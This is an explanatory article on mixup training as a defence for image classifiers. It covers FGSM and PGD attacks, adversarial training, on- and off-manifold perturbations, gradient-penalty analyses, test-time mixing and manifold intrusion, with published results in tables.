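# Mixup Training as an Adversarial Defence and Its Limits on and off the Data Manifold

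## Adversarial attacks, the data manifold and mixup

Mixup trains a classifier, usually an image classifier, on blends of examples. Each blend is an average of two examples with a random weight, and its label is an average of their labels with the same weight. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup*, mainly to raise accuracy on new data. They also reported that it made classifiers less sensitive to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. This second claim matters if it holds up, because mixup adds almost no computation to training, while the standard defence adds a great deal.

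Whether mixup training protects a model depends on the attack. Most attacks change pixels directly and leave an image covered in faint noise. Others change an image only in ways that keep it realistic, such as thickening a pen stroke or tilting a digit.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with true label $y$, and $L(f(x), y)$ the loss, which is large when $f$ gives little probability to $y$. Training changes the weights of $f$ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ to raise it. The altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if a person would still label it $y$ but $f$ does not.

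Without a limit on $\delta$, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, most often set in the max norm, where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. (The common alternative is the $L_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change.) Researchers quote budgets in steps of 1/255, the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values when they are scaled to run from 0 to 1. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

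In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose the model computes $w^\top x$ over $n$ pixels, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this shift grows with the number of pixels, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. That $\epsilon$ is large, but the images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

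The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to any network whose gradient the attacker can compute:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

For logistic regression this is exactly the worst change within the budget. For a deep network it is a guess, since the gradient at $x$ may point the wrong way a short distance from $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects the guess as it goes, with many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

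$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. In the max norm, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, four steps in one direction reach the edge, and the attack uses the remaining steps to look for a better point inside the box or on its surface.

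In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly and concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a higher loss. Surviving PGD is therefore considerably better evidence that a defence works than surviving FGSM, which is weak evidence.

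### Adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a defended classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share after an attack. Robust accuracy is specific to an attack and its budget, and it is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack within that budget.

The standard defence, and the natural comparison for mixup, is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the classifier's weights $\theta$:

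$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates for each batch. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven gradient computations instead of the usual one.

Adversarial training works up to a point. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the RobustBench entries, which run to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack (an ensemble of four attacks) at 8/255, and 93.6% clean accuracy. All 98 models in that track averaged 53.44% robust and 87.49% clean accuracy. Bunzel focused mainly on the loss of clean accuracy, which was on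 average 7.59 percentage points lower in these models than in undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture.

### The data manifold

A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static, so pixel values chosen at random would almost never form a legible digit.

As a handwritten 3 is tilted a little at a time, its images trace a curve through the 784-dimensional space. Huang (2025) points out in *Research on Key Techniques for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that if the 3 can also change size, the images fill a two-dimensional surface. Stroke width and the shape of the loops add a few more dimensions. All plausible 3s together form a thin, curved sheet, and the 8s form another. These sheets are the data manifold, and the classifier's decision boundary has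 to pass between them.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, distinguish a manifold's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates that describe a small patch of it, from its ambient dimension, the dimension of the space around it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose images have 150,528 pixel values each. The idea that real data lie on or near a manifold is a hypothesis, and machine-learning papers use the word "manifold" more loosely than geometers do.

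The picture suggests why pixel attacks succeed. A classifier assigns a label to every point in the space, but its training images cover only the sheet. If the sheet of 3s had ten dimensions, then at any point on it, 774 of the 784 independent directions would lead off the sheet, into regions where no training image constrained the label. FGSM and PGD on pixels can use all of those directions, so they are off-manifold attacks. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives a simple example from a set of handwritten characters. Some background pixels have the same value in every image, so changing any of them produces an image that the data distribution could never contain.

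### Attacks on the latent code

To stay on the sheet, an attacker needs a way to move along it. A generator supplies one. This is a model $G$ that turns a short vector $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$, and training on real images makes its outputs resemble them. The attacker first looks for the code whose image comes closest to $x$, a step known as inversion, and then perturbs the code. The two objectives differ only in where the perturbation enters:

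$$\text{off-manifold:}\quad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

$$\text{on-manifold:}\quad \max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(G(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, use the names OM-FGSM and OM-PGD for the one-step and many-step attacks on the second objective. OM-FGSM produces the image

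$$x_{\text{adv}} = G\Big(z + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(f(G(z)), y)\big)\Big),$$

and OM-PGD repeats smaller steps of size $\mu$ on the code, then generates an image from the last one:

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(z^{t} + \mu\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(f(G(z^{t})), y)\big)\Big).$$

(Huang's printed formula for OM-PGD adds the latent step to the generated image. That cannot be right, since the two vectors generally have different lengths.)

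By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is the pixel gradient multiplied by the transpose of $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $G$. This multiplication removes every part of the pixel gradient that points off the surface formed by the generator's outputs, which leaves a much smaller space to search. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that an attack confined to a generator's outputs has at most as many dimensions to search as the latent code has.

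Moving an image along the data manifold can change its true label, which pixel noise rarely does. For example, a 5 can be changed gradually into a 6 while looking realistic at every step, and a classifier that then answers "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution.

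### Why the two budgets do not compare

Papers often report the pixel and latent budgets close together, but the two numbers are on different scales. Stutz and colleagues set both to 0.3. For pixels that run from 0 to 1, this allows a change of 30% of the full range. Their latent codes had ten coordinates, each limited to the interval from −2 to 2, so 0.3 is only 7.5% of that range. Lin and colleagues used 4/255, about 0.016, for pixels and 0.02 for codes, but the similarity between these numbers is coincidental and doesn't make the budgets equivalent.

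A small latent change $\zeta$ alters the image by roughly $J\zeta$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian, so the size of the alteration depends on the code and on the direction of $\zeta$. A step of 0.02 may barely darken a few pixels at one code and reshape an object at another. The overall scale of the latent space is also arbitrary. A second generator $G'(z) = G(z/10)$ produces exactly the same images as $G$, but an attacker needs a budget ten times as large to reach them. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) perturbs codes and, to keep within a pixel budget, penalises excess pixel changes after generating the image, on the ground that clipping the code has "no principled correspondence" to a pixel limit.

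So if a classifier keeps 40% accuracy under PGD and 60% under OM-PGD, nobody can infer that it resists on-manifold attacks better. The sound comparison is between classifiers under the same attack, budget and generator. Lin and colleagues provide one. They used photographs that they had rebuilt with a generator, so that every image lay exactly on a known manifold, and attacked with 50 steps:

| Training | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, OM-PGD |
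| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Adversarial, on latent codes | 0.25% | 27.53% |

Each kind of adversarial training helped mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Training on latent codes left the classifier almost defenceless against pixel changes, and training on pixels helped only slightly against changes to latent codes. A defence tested against only one kind of attack could be similarly weak against others.

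### Input mixup

Mixup's original form, input mixup, needs neither an attack nor a generator. Given two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, with labels written as vectors that hold a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, it trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha).$$

The Beta distribution gives weights between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how much mixing occurs. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, which makes all weights equally likely. One of their ImageNet settings was $\alpha = 0.2$, which puts most weights near 0 or 1, so a typical blend is one image with a trace of another. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, mixup reduces to ordinary training.

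In an example with two-pixel images, a cat is $(0.9, 0.1)$, a dog is $(0.2, 0.6)$, and the mixing weight is 0.7. The first blended pixel is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$, and the second is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25$. The blend gets a soft label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a classifier that predicts "cat" with 99% confidence on this blend has a loss of about 1.39, while one that predicts 70% cat and 30% dog has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the predicted probabilities to change linearly between the two examples.

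Other methods combine images differently. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, describe most of them with one formula, $\tilde{x} = B \odot x_1 + (1-B) \odot x_2$, in which a mask $B$ gives each pixel its own weight. Input mixup sets every entry of the mask to $\lambda$, while patch methods use only zeros and ones, which pastes a piece of one image into the other.

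A program can also blend something other than pixels, but papers use "latent representations" for two different things. Zhang and colleagues, who tried mixing them, meant the classifier's internal activations partway through its layers, and Lewy and Mańdziuk use the phrase in the same way. Huang means the vector that goes into a generator. The classifier $f$ computes its activations from an image, and a blend of two such vectors continues through the remaining layers without ever becoming a picture. The generator $G$ turns a blend of two input vectors into a new picture. "Hidden features" is the safer name for the classifier's activations, which leaves "latent code" for the generator's input.

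None of these blends is chosen by searching for the classifier's weak points, which is a reason to doubt that training on them defends against attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on random pixel noise as a control, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% with no defence and 17.9% after adversarial training. Unlike noise, blends always lead from one real example towards another. But a pixel blend of a 3 and an 8 superimposes the two digits and lies off the manifold, while a blend of two latent codes can stay on it. Which of the two attacks, if either, does training on such blends help against?

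## Mixing pixels with input mixup

Input mixup's reputation as a defence goes back to an experiment on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 image classifiers, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. They attacked with FGSM and with a ten-step version of it, and let each pixel change by at most 4, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. In the white-box tests, the attacker computed gradients from the model under attack. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed them from the first ordinary model and tried the resulting images on the other two. Subtracting the reported error rates from 100% gives these robust accuracies:

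| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, white-box | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten-step, white-box | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, black-box | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Ten-step, black-box | 42.7% | 59.1% |

Zhang and colleagues described the mixup model as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM, the ratio of 24.8 to 9.3. They also acknowledged that neither model withstood the ten-step white-box attack. The mixup model did slightly worse against that attack by top-5 error (95.8% compared with 93.4%), which counts an answer as wrong only if the true class is missing from the model's five best guesses.

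The black-box gains are harder to interpret because the attacker's gradients came from an ordinary model, which probably resembled the ordinary target more closely than the mixup target. Some of mixup's advantage may come from that mismatch. Testing with gradients from a second mixup model would have helped separate this effect from any real gain in robustness.

### The mixup loss as ordinary loss plus penalties

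Zhang and colleagues suggested that mixup penalises the gradient of the loss "along the most plausible directions", such as the directions towards other training images. In support, they showed that a mixup model had smaller gradients than an ordinary one at points between CIFAR-10 training images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derived such a penalty from the mixup loss itself. (The first authors of the two papers are different Zhangs.)

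The derivation is easiest to follow with two classes. Let the label $y$ be 0 or 1, let $s(x)$ be the classifier's score for image $x$, and let $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$ be the probability it gives to class 1. The usual loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{s(x)}\big) - y\,s(x).$$

The first step removes the soft labels. Because this loss is linear in $y$, a blend with the soft label 0.7 has the same average loss as a blend whose label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Now group the blends by the example that supplied the label. Mixup turns out to be equivalent to keeping each training image's own label and moving the image $x_i$ part of the way towards a random training image $r$:

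$$x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \alpha).$$

This Beta distribution puts more probability near 1 because the image with more weight in a blend is more likely to supply its label. On average, the image that supplies the label moves a third of the way towards the other image with $\alpha = 1$, and a seventh of the way with $\alpha = 0.2$. It moves more than halfway and still keeps its label in a quarter of cases with $\alpha = 1$. Blends at the same point then have conflicting hard labels, and the best a classifier can do is predict the average of those labels.

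The second step is a Taylor expansion in the step size $1-\lambda$. Write $p_i$ for $p(x_i)$, $g_i$ for the gradient of the score at $x_i$, $H_i$ for its matrix of second derivatives, and $\bar{x}$ for the average training image. Up to second order, the mixup loss is the ordinary loss plus three terms:

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, g_i^\top(\bar{x} - x_i)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(g_i^\top (r - x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

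$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, \mathbb{E}_r\Big[(r-x_i)^\top H_i\,(r-x_i)\Big]$$

The gradient penalty $R_2$ is never negative, and it grows when the gradient implies large changes in score between $x_i$ and other training images. $R_3$ depends on the curvature of the score and can raise or lower the loss. For networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the score is piecewise linear, so $R_3$ is zero almost everywhere. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximation stayed close to the true mixup loss throughout training on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, for both logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network.

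*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) illustrates the flattening with a one-dimensional example. The inputs are −1 and 1, and label 1 occurs in a quarter of the examples at −1 and three quarters of those at 1. Ordinary logistic regression fits both frequencies exactly with a slope of $\log 3$. Between the two inputs, its prediction follows an S-shaped curve, while the average mixup label follows a straight line. At 0.5, the prediction is 0.634 and the average label is 0.625. Lowering the slope slightly below $\log 3$ therefore reduces the mixup loss, so mixup training learns a flatter curve.

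### Directions that the penalty misses

The differences $r - x_i$ between training examples determine how heavily $R_2$ penalizes each part of the gradient. Suppose the training images vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. For an image at the average of the data, $R_2$ penalizes the same slope 10,000 times as heavily along the first direction as along the second. If a background pixel has the same value in every training image, $R_2$ does not penalize a slope along that pixel at all.

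For a constant pixel, this holds for the full mixup loss as well as for its approximation. Every blend of the training images has the same value at that pixel, so the classifier never trains on an example where the value changes. An attacker can still change it by any amount within the perturbation budget. Photographs have few constant pixels, but they vary little in some directions. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a fine checkerboard pattern is nearly absent from the data and almost unpenalised.

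The formula suggests that input mixup leaves a classifier exposed in many of the directions that off-manifold attacks use. Zhang, Deng and colleagues did not test this inference, and other parts of the training setup can reduce this exposure. Weight decay limits slopes in every direction, and a convolutional network cannot set the slope at each pixel independently because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

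Pixel blends usually leave the data manifold, so mixup penalises some off-manifold directions, namely those that lead from one training image towards another. Its penalties are heaviest in the directions in which the data vary most. This might help against changes to a latent code, but only tests with a generator can show whether it does.

### What the bound on adversarial loss guarantees

Zhang, Deng and colleagues went on to compare the expanded mixup loss with the loss under attack. To first order, an $L_2$ attack of length $\rho$ raises the loss on $x_i$ by at most $\rho\,|p_i - y_i|\,\lVert g_i\rVert$. Their argument shows that $R_1$ is at least this large for some $\rho$, under several assumptions. The classifier labels every training image correctly, the average training image is zero, and the score satisfies $s(x) = \nabla s(x)^\top x$. The last condition holds for ReLU networks without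 bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. $R_1$ then simplifies to

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i |p_i - y_i|\,|s(x_i)|, \qquad |s(x_i)| = \lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,|\cos(g_i, x_i)|.$$

This matches the first-order effect of an attack of length

$$\rho_i = \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;\lVert x_i\rVert\;|\cos(g_i, x_i)|,$$

and $R_2$ covers the second-order effect of the same attack. (The published theorem replaces $\lVert x_i\rVert$ with a lower bound on the length of all training images.) Lowering the approximate mixup loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss.

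The amount of protection depends on $\rho_i$, which depends on the trained classifier. The quantity $\lVert x_i\rVert\,|\cos(g_i,x_i)|$ equals $|s(x_i)|/\lVert g_i\rVert$, which is a gradient-based estimate of the distance from $x_i$ to the decision boundary. With $\alpha = 1$, the protected radius is a third of that estimate. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, so no attack within the radius could change the predicted class anyway. The theorem limits how much the loss rises within the radius, but it doesn't guarantee that the boundary is far away.

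The same formula shows why the bound can cover every direction even though the penalty misses some. A steep slope along a constant pixel doesn't change the mixup loss, but it makes $g_i$ longer and so shrinks $\rho_i$. If that slope is ten times as large as the rest of the gradient, the protected radius falls by a factor of about ten.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues tracked the cosine while training a small ReLU network on 100 synthetic points with ten coordinates each. Its smallest value over the training points rose from 0.0000227 to 0.0611, and for several points it ended above 0.8. They also proved that the radius has a constant lower bound if the possible solutions of training don't point in too many different directions. That bound depends on constants they did not estimate for images.

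The theorem is also limited because it compares two second-order approximations, which can be far from the true losses when a classifier is very confident. For example, if an attack pushes the score of a class 1 image from 10 down to −10, the true loss becomes about 10, but the second-order approximation gives about 0.01. The approximation is so low because it multiplies every change by a factor close to $1 - p_i$, which is tiny here. Mixup discourages such confidence, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

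Zhang, Deng and colleagues claimed only that mixup can help against small attacks, "which tend to be single-step attacks", and left iterative attacks to future work. Their attack experiment used FGSM on 1,000 test images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and mixup gave the higher robust accuracy.

### Accuracy under many-step attacks

Plain mixup gives almost no protection against PGD. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with mixup and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. Untargeted PGD cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 3.6% after 10 steps and 3.1% after 200. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 5.5% after 10 steps and 5.2% after 200. Targeted PGD, which pushes an image towards one chosen wrong class, left accuracy at 1% or less on both datasets. An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class,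 so at full strength it should do at least as well as a targeted one. It did worse here, so even 200 steps missed some adversarial examples.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, compared mixup with ordinary training under both FGSM and PGD, using a larger network called WRN-34-10:

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 4.60% | 21.43% |
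| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.43% | 6.22% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 38.78% | 53.64% |
| SVHN | PGD | 9.78% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 2.81% | 7.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 5.98% | 15.15% |

On SVHN, mixup improved accuracy under FGSM by almost 15 percentage points but reduced it under PGD. On CIFAR-100, both models were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, which is suspicious because PGD is the stronger attack when it works properly. Wang and colleagues also reported 20.93% PGD accuracy for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where a well-tuned attack would normally reduce accuracy to almost zero. Their PGD accuracy figures are probably too high.

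Gradient masking could explain why the two attacks give such different results. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) describes it as a defence that succeeds only by making the gradient less useful to the attacker. A misleading gradient at the starting point is enough to defeat FGSM, while PGD can recover in its later steps. In one FGSM comparison from the same paper, accuracy was 71.51% with input mixup, 56.10% with adversarial training using seven-step PGD, and 36.32% with ordinary training. Because mixup scores higher than adversarial training on this test, the test is a poor guide to accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

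PGD can also miss adversarial examples, which is why *MixedNUTS* (2024) uses AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one of them targeted, and a black-box attack. It appeared in 2020, after Pang and colleagues ran their tests, and Wang and colleagues did not use it. AutoAttack is unlikely to change the conclusion about plain mixup, because targeted PGD had already reduced the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' models to 1% or less.

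### How much of the gain comes from soft labels

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and the labels alone may account for much of its success against FGSM. Label smoothing is a simpler way to get soft labels. It leaves the images alone and moves a fixed share of each label's probability from the true class to the others. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation, with and without soft labels, and measured accuracy under FGSM:

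| Training | Without soft labels | With soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.60% | 16.67% |
| Mixup | 3.91% | 21.14% |
| Random erasing | 5.59% | 41.56% |
| RandAugment | 6.37% | 43.48% |

Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and RandAugment applies random standard edits such as rotations. Without soft labels, the mixup model did no better than the ordinary one. Adding soft labels to ordinary training, with no mixing, gained 12.07 points, about three quarters of the 16.54-point difference between ordinary training and full mixup. Wang and colleagues concluded that mixup's robustness comes mainly from its soft labels rather than from mixing the images.

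The ordinary-training row is the best evidence for this conclusion. The mixup row is harder to interpret, because removing soft labels from mixup removes smoothing and also stops a blend's label from reflecting its proportions. A blend that is 55% cat and 45% dog presumably has to count as entirely one or the other, and the classifier no longer learns to change its prediction gradually between them. The drop to 3.91% shows that mixup needs its mixed labels, but it doesn't show that ordinary label smoothing could replace them.

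The experiment also measured only FGSM accuracy, which gradient masking may inflate. It therefore helps explain why mixup looked robust in early tests, but provides less evidence of how well mixup protects against a determined attacker.

In an earlier ablation on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found a test error on clean images of 4.24% with mixup and 5.18% with ordinary training, taking the better of two weight-decay settings for each method. Label smoothing alone reached 5.02%, and mixing only the images reached 5.17%, so neither component alone gave most of the benefit. Soft labels may well explain mixup's FGSM scores but not its higher accuracy on clean images.

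### CutMix and Puzzle Mix

Other methods combine regions of two images instead of overlaying the whole images. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) describes CutMix as replacing a random patch of one image with the patch from the same location in another. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) chooses the regions by saliency, a measure of how strongly each part of an image affects the classifier, so that the mixed image keeps the informative parts of both.

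Neither CutMix nor Puzzle Mix makes a model robust to PGD. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CutMix kept 23.43% accuracy under FGSM and 4.89% under PGD, much like mixup. Puzzle Mix kept 4.92% and 1.31%, close to ordinary training. CutMix relied less on soft labels than mixup did, since it reached 14.52% under FGSM without them. Its score with soft labels is uncertain. The ablation lists the same clean and robust accuracy for CutMix and mixup, but the two differ in the main results, so one row of the ablation is probably a copying error.

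The Puzzle Mix paper's own results are no more encouraging. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its model misclassified 92.70% of FGSM examples. The paper also reports that Puzzle Mix beat other mixup methods under PGD, but the Puzzle Mix model in that comparison had trained on adversarial perturbations with a probability of 10%, so the result cannot be attributed to mixing alone. Some models that are robust to AutoAttack use CutMix, such as those in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), but they use it to supplement adversarial training.

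### Mixing at test time

Pang and colleagues argued that a mixup model wastes what it has learned if it classifies an attacked image directly. Their method, Mixup Inference, blends the image again before classifying it:

1. Choose a clean image $x_s$ at random from a pool of examples.
2. Blend it with the input $x$ to get $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_s$, with a fixed weight $\lambda$.
3. Classify the blend.
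4. Repeat with new clean images (30 times in their experiments) and average the predictions.

If the input contains a perturbation $\delta$, the blend contains only $\lambda\delta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a change of 8/255 shrinks to 4/255. The attacker also designed the perturbation for one image, but each blend places it on a different background. The true image becomes fainter too, so the method needs a mixup model. If predictions change linearly between images, the true class keeps a share of about $\lambda$ in every blend, while the contributions of the random partners spread over many classes.

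One version draws its partners only from classes other than the one the model first predicted, so that they add no support to a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 3.1% to 18.3%. The same procedure on an ordinarily trained model gave only 6.1%, which supports the view that the linear behaviour matters. A second version uses mixing first to detect suspicious inputs, then applies the defence only to those, and it reached 30.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.9% in the first version and 82.9% in the second, and each image needed dozens of passes through the network. Random cropping and resizing at test time, an existing defence without mixing, did nearly as well as the second version, with 28.3% robust and 83.3% clean accuracy.

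All these scores come from an attacker who did not know about the defence and computed gradients from the classifier alone. Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that averaged perturbations over many random blends, and they still found some improvement. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) later presented stronger adaptive attacks on thirteen published defences, including Mixup Inference, which reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the original claims.

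## Mixed samples that contradict real data

A blend of two images can look like a real image of something else. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) gives an example from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which an even blend of a 1 and a 5 resembles an 8. Mixup labels this blend half 1 and half 5, but the real 8s in the training set are labelled 8, so the classifier trains on conflicting labels for nearly the same image. Guo and colleagues named this problem manifold intrusion. It occurs when a mixed sample falls on or near a real example whose label differs from the mixed label.

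The argument assumes that every point on the data manifold has exactly one correct class. If two images from different classes blend into a point on the manifold, mixup labels that point as a mixture of two classes, which cannot be correct. The formal proof covers only pairs with different labels, but two images of the same class can also blend into a point that belongs to another class, and that case is easier to calculate.

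### Three points on a line

Suppose the training set has three points on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1. Mixup can average the two A points into a new point at 1 labelled A, which contradicts the real B point there. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this dataset in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* to show that mixup can make a network misclassify its training data.

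They also point out that a discontinuous classifier could avoid this contradiction. Because the mixing weight is continuous, two A points almost never blend to exactly 1, so such a classifier would answer B at 1 and something else on either side. Neural networks are continuous, so the labels of nearby blends also affect their answer at 1.

With $\alpha = 1$, the effect on the boundary is easy to work out. Blends between 0 and 1 come either from the A at 0 and the B, or from the two A points. Both pairings are equally common, but the A–A blends spread over twice the distance, so they are half as dense. At position $x$, an A–B blend has the label $1-x$ for class A, and an A–A blend has the label 1. The average label for class A is therefore

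$$q_A(x) = \frac{2(1-x) + 1}{3} = 1 - \frac{2x}{3}.$$

Without the A–A blends, the average would be $1-x$ and the boundary would lie at 0.5. With them, the boundary lies at 0.75 and the one on the other side moves from 1.5 to 1.25, which halves the width of the region for B. An attacker then has to move the B point only 0.25 instead of 0.5, though the A points become harder to attack.

Larger values of $\alpha$ worsen the conflict because they make nearly all blends midpoints. Near the B point at 1, A–A blends are twice as common as blends of B with itself, so the average label approaches two-thirds A. When Chidambaram and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on the three points, the predicted probability of class A at the B point was 0.156 with $\alpha = 1$, 0.603 with $\alpha = 32$ and 0.650 with $\alpha = 128$, so the last two networks misclassified it. Such large values are unusual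 in practice, but Chidambaram and colleagues also built similar datasets on which $\alpha = 1$ fails.

### Harmless and harmful blends

Most pixel blends don't look like real images, but this alone does no harm, because a blend that lies away from the data has no real label to contradict. Guo and colleagues consider these blends the useful part of mixup, since they constrain the classifier in regions where the training set does not. An overlay in which both a 3 and an 8 are visible is one such blend. A blend is harmful when it looks like a clean 8 but has a different label.

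Harmful blends should be more common in data with few dimensions. On a line, the path between two points crosses every point in between, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it will usually miss the other examples. *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) tested 38 datasets with at most 20 features each, removing every blend whose nearest real example belonged to neither of the blended classes. Accuracy rose by more than one percentage point on 24 datasets and changed by less than that on the other 14.

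For images, the evidence of collisions is weaker. Chidambaram and colleagues generated near-even blends from a fifth of the training images and measured the distance from each blend to images of other classes. The smallest distance was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, which they judged easily large enough for a deep network to fit both the blend and the image. Networks trained on such blends also classified the original training images almost as accurately as ordinary networks did. Chidambaram and colleagues concluded that these results challenge Guo and colleagues' suggestion that collisions explain mixup's poor accuracy at high $\alpha$ on these datasets.

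That doesn't rule out milder interference. A blend that looks like an 8 can be far from every real 8 in pixel distance and still affect how the network classifies new 8s. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) instead measures distance inside the network, as the average squared distance between the hidden features of blends and those of the nearest real example from another class. On CIFAR-100 it was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five mixing methods. The paper suggests that most blends fall in empty space between the classes, although a few could still land close to a real example from another class without changing the average much.

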